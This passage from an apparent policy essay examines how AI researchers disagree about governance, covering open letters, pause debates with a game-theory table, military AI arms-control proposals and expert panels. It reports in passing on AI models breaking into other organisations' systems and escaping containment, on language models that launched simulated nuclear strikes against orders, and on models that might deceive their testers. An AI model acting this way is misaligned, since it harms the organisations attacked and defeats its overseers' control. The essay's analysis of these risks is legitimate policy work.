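| November 2026 | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | More than 1,000 people, from AI safety researchers to supporters of faster development |

The first statement attracted both company heads and their critics because it was one sentence long and named no policy. The signatories disagreed when they had to consider a specific policy. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed it, as did other leading researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. The governor vetoed the bill.

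The 2025 statement did propose a policy, a prohibition on building superintelligence, and none of the three company heads signed it. Governments would still face difficult decisions about how to define superintelligence, how to find out whether a company was close to building it, and how many scientists make a broad consensus. Supporters of the prohibition could disagree about all of these.

In *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*, Hsiao (2026) presents the July letter as a sign that the industry is moving from voluntary promises to formal governance. But the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say that society "may need the option to buy time" and that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Fortune (2026)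 called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Researchers who want to stop next month could sign such a letter alongside those who hope never to use the option.

The scientists' October letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), comes closest to a programme. It was a response to incidents earlier in the year in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. Its signatories, who included Bengio and Hinton according to *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026), ask developers to isolate such models immediately. They also want an international body to develop standards for safely giving the models more access, and to keep a record of failures that would eventually become public.

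They agreed on this policy without agreeing on what causes the problem. In their letter, they acknowledge that one reader may blame the models for pursuing goals their developers did not intend, while another may blame the companies for careless security. Isolating the models would help in either case. Haas would have expected the shared policy to come from shared beliefs about causes, but these scientists only needed to agree that nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do. Their agreement may not last once the international body has to decide when a model can go back online, because that decision depends on which explanation is right.

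The signatories of the November statement had even less in common. The Next Web reported that the statement's organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. People who want all such work to stop could sign because they object to the racing, as could people who want it to go faster and object to the warning. A legislator therefore can't tell from the signatures which policies either group would support.

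Signature lists are also weak evidence of agreement because they leave out everyone who read the text and declined to sign. Organisers choose wording that will attract many people, so the least specific texts tend to get the most signatures. A legislator who wants to know whether AI researchers support a particular limit would learn more from a proper survey that asks about that limit and states its drawbacks.

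### Extinction and present harms

AI researchers have long disagreed about which dangers deserve attention first. Some worry mainly that people will lose control of very capable systems. Others want governments to deal with discrimination, invasions of privacy and poor working conditions, which AI already causes or makes worse. The critics quoted by Scientific American think the first group distracts politicians from these problems.

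The two groups want governments to regulate different things. A law against discrimination applies to the bank or employer that uses an AI system, and may cover quite simple systems. A law to prevent loss of control over AI has to apply to the developer, before release and perhaps during training, and can exempt simple systems. Congress could pass both, but it has limited time and the groups compete for it.

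Many researchers belong to neither camp. In the 2023 survey, more than half the respondents thought that false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of the same people put the probability of extinction well above zero. Some measures would also address both kinds of concern. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's records could look for biased decisions and for signs that a model had deceived its testers.

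Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who are weapons specialists, describe a different gap in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, between people who fear extinction or loss of control and people who ask whether AI could help a terrorist build a bomb or start a pandemic. They think much of the practical work concerns problems between these two, such as how AI affects the way nuclear powers interpret warnings. In April 2026 they helped bring together more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, weapons laboratories and universities at Asilomar, California, in a process inspired by Pugwash. The organisers then published seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Several leading AI companies and states have endorsed continuing the meetings, but not any particular limit.

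### Pausing or building carefully

Researchers who fear the same catastrophe still disagree about whether to stop AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it. Others, including many at frontier AI companies, prefer to keep building with better safeguards. They argue that if cautious developers stop, less cautious ones will take the lead, and that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them.

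The two sides no longer disagree much about the danger itself. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that leading AI scientists endorsed his warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving the government's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

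Whether Bessent is right depends partly on how large the risk is. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors. Each values succeeding alone at 100, a tie at 70 (both succeed or both wait), its rival succeeding alone at 40, and a disaster that ruins both at 0. Each country that starts has the same independent chance of causing the disaster. The table shows the average result for one country.

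| Chance of disaster per country | Rival waits: start / wait | Rival starts: start / wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 / 70 | 44.8 / 32 | Start, whatever the rival does |
| 40% | 60 / 70 | 25.2 / 24 | Do the same as the rival |
| 50% | 50 / 70 | 17.5 / 20 | Wait, whatever the rival does |

At 20%, both countries start and get 44.8 each, although each would get 70 if both waited. Only an agreement with strong enforcement would hold them back, because each gains by cheating. At 40%, each is content to wait if it is confident that the other is waiting, so inspections and reassurance could be enough. At 50%, neither needs a treaty and Bessent's argument fails, because waiting is better even if China goes ahead.

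The values are invented, and real governments would not agree on the odds or on what counts as a tie. But the example shows how three researchers who all consider self-improving AI extremely dangerous could correctly recommend three different policies because their estimates differ by a few tens of percentage points. Answers about extinction in the 2023 survey varied by more than that.

Better evidence might narrow the range, but the theory is also at an early stage. Conitzer (2026) analyses the same kind of choice between two parties in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* and argues that experts do not yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The arms controllers had such a framework for missile defence by the early 1960s, even if they could not test it.

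Experts also disagree about whom an agreement would have to include. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 350 experts, not all of them AI researchers. Of these, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. The first forecast depends on better models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, and the second on new methods making them cheap to build. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the danger if the first group is right, but would at best delay it if the second is. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

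### Two plans for researchers to help design arms control

Researchers also disagree about military work, which some refuse and others consider a duty. Thousands signed the 2015 letters against autonomous weapons, but two recent papers argue that researchers should take a more technical role, helping governments write and check the rules.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose special oversight for systems that depend on modern AI, and carry its risks, if the AI helps to choose targets or apply force. They reject both a blanket ban on autonomous weapons and the view that existing rules are enough. The oversight would cover software that only advises a commander, because people under pressure often accept a machine's advice. It would not cover older weapons such as the Israeli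 Harpy of the 1980s, which looks for radar signals in a simple and predictable way.

Their main technical proposal is a set of international standards for testing such systems. A targeting model that works in temperate Europe may fail in the tropics, and its operators may not notice. Researchers would therefore help define how well a weapon must perform in unfamiliar conditions and which failures its developers must record. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal their secrets. A voluntary group of governments would update the standards, which the authors prefer to a fixed treaty because AI changes quickly.

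They also want to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers. Their last two proposals would protect researchers. Governments would clarify when civilian data centres, models and scientists become lawful military targets, and universities would declare how they keep civilian research separate from military work. Most of the authors are at Harvard Medical School, and Wilson might point out that they have an interest in open academic research, though they state it in the paper's title.

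Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are less willing to let governments check themselves. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, and start from how inspectors verified nuclear treaties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model would start a war. In experiments the paper cites, language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders.

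They propose several kinds of research to fill this gap:

- Researchers and diplomats would work out which parts of a military system inspectors could examine, such as its code, training data or activity logs, without learning more than they need to.
- Engineers would develop safeguards that are hard to remove, and equipment to monitor how much computing power each country uses for military AI.
- Experiments would test whether military systems become more dangerous as they use more computing power. If they do, negotiators could limit computing power much as they once limited missile launchers.

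The last idea, a limit on military computing, would give negotiators something to count. But armed forces now use general-purpose models such as Gemini, which companies train in civilian data centres, so the limit would miss most of the work that makes these models capable. Extending it to all computing would bring back the dispute over civilian AI that the proposal was meant to avoid.

Fujimoto and Benz come closer to the old theory of stability when they discuss human control. They suggest that each country should insist that its adversary keep people in charge of its weapons. A country need not trust those people to benefit, because a rival's general is less dangerous than a rival's machine that nobody can predict or explain. Schelling similarly suggested that each side might benefit from the other having better radar.

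They acknowledge that it may be too early for a treaty, and would start with measures that make military AI less secret. They also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research serves both medicine and warfare, and because many private companies do it. Military AI has both problems, and software is also easier to hide than a laboratory.

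Both papers call for AI researchers to work with arms control specialists, but they differ on what the researchers should do first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want tests of how weapons perform, run by the government that owns the weapons. Fujimoto and Benz want checks whose results a rival could believe, and they give much more weight to the risk that models will deceive the people who train them. A government could start the tests on its own, but the checks require a rival's cooperation and technology that does not exist yet.

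### Expert bodies that do not recommend policies

Governments have tried to establish common ground by asking experts only about the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Xu (2026) writes in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in 2026, and that over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported them. The experts summarise research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but make no specific policy recommendations.

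The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country or institution. Their annual summary of the evidence may be "policy-relevant" but must be "non-prescriptive".

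These limits make the reports possible. China and Britain can support the same summary because it commits neither to anything, and a scientist can help write it without endorsing a colleague's politics. The reports could also bring researchers' beliefs about causes closer together, which Haas considered essential. Stephen Clare, the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, recalled that policymakers had found little consensus even about the technical facts.

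But people can accept the same facts and want different laws. Xu quotes the report's finding that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. One reader may conclude that developers should need permission to publish powerful models. Another may reply that academics and poorer countries depend on published models, and that a few companies would otherwise control the technology. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh one group's safety against another's access.

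Haas's experts had a policy aim and pressed governments to adopt it. The members of these two bodies may press for policies in their own time, as Bengio often does, but not in the reports. Governments can therefore praise the science and still choose any policy.

### Arms controllers disagreed too

The best reply to concerns about disagreement among AI researchers is that the arms controllers were also divided, over disarmament for instance, and still helped to produce the ABM Treaty. Physicists in general disagreed even more. Edward Teller, for example, opposed the test ban that Hans Bethe supported. A survey of every American physicist in 1960 would probably not have found an agreed programme either. Adler attributes the influence to an organised minority that agreed about missile defence.

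The surveys do not rule out influence for AI researchers. A smaller group could organise around a narrower claim, and the October letter suggests one: if nobody can predict what a model capable of hacking will do, connecting it to the internet risks an attack nobody ordered, so developers should isolate it and report any escape. Specialists from two disciplines and many countries have agreed on this. Nearly all the researchers Field interviewed also favoured more transparency, and the American and Chinese governments have already agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

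However, isolating dangerous models would do little to slow the competition to build better ones, which many of the worried researchers most want to change. The argument against missile defence addressed the arms race directly, because it gave each government a selfish reason to give up a weapon. Researchers who want a slowdown need an equally selfish reason for Washington and Beijing to wait. As the two-country example shows, that depends heavily on an estimate of risk they do not share.

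A minority also cannot claim to speak for the whole field, so a government that dislikes its advice can ask other experts. Eisenhower heard the case against a test ban from Teller and Ernest Lawrence, two of the country's best-known physicists. A president who does not want to limit AI could find equally distinguished researchers who agree.
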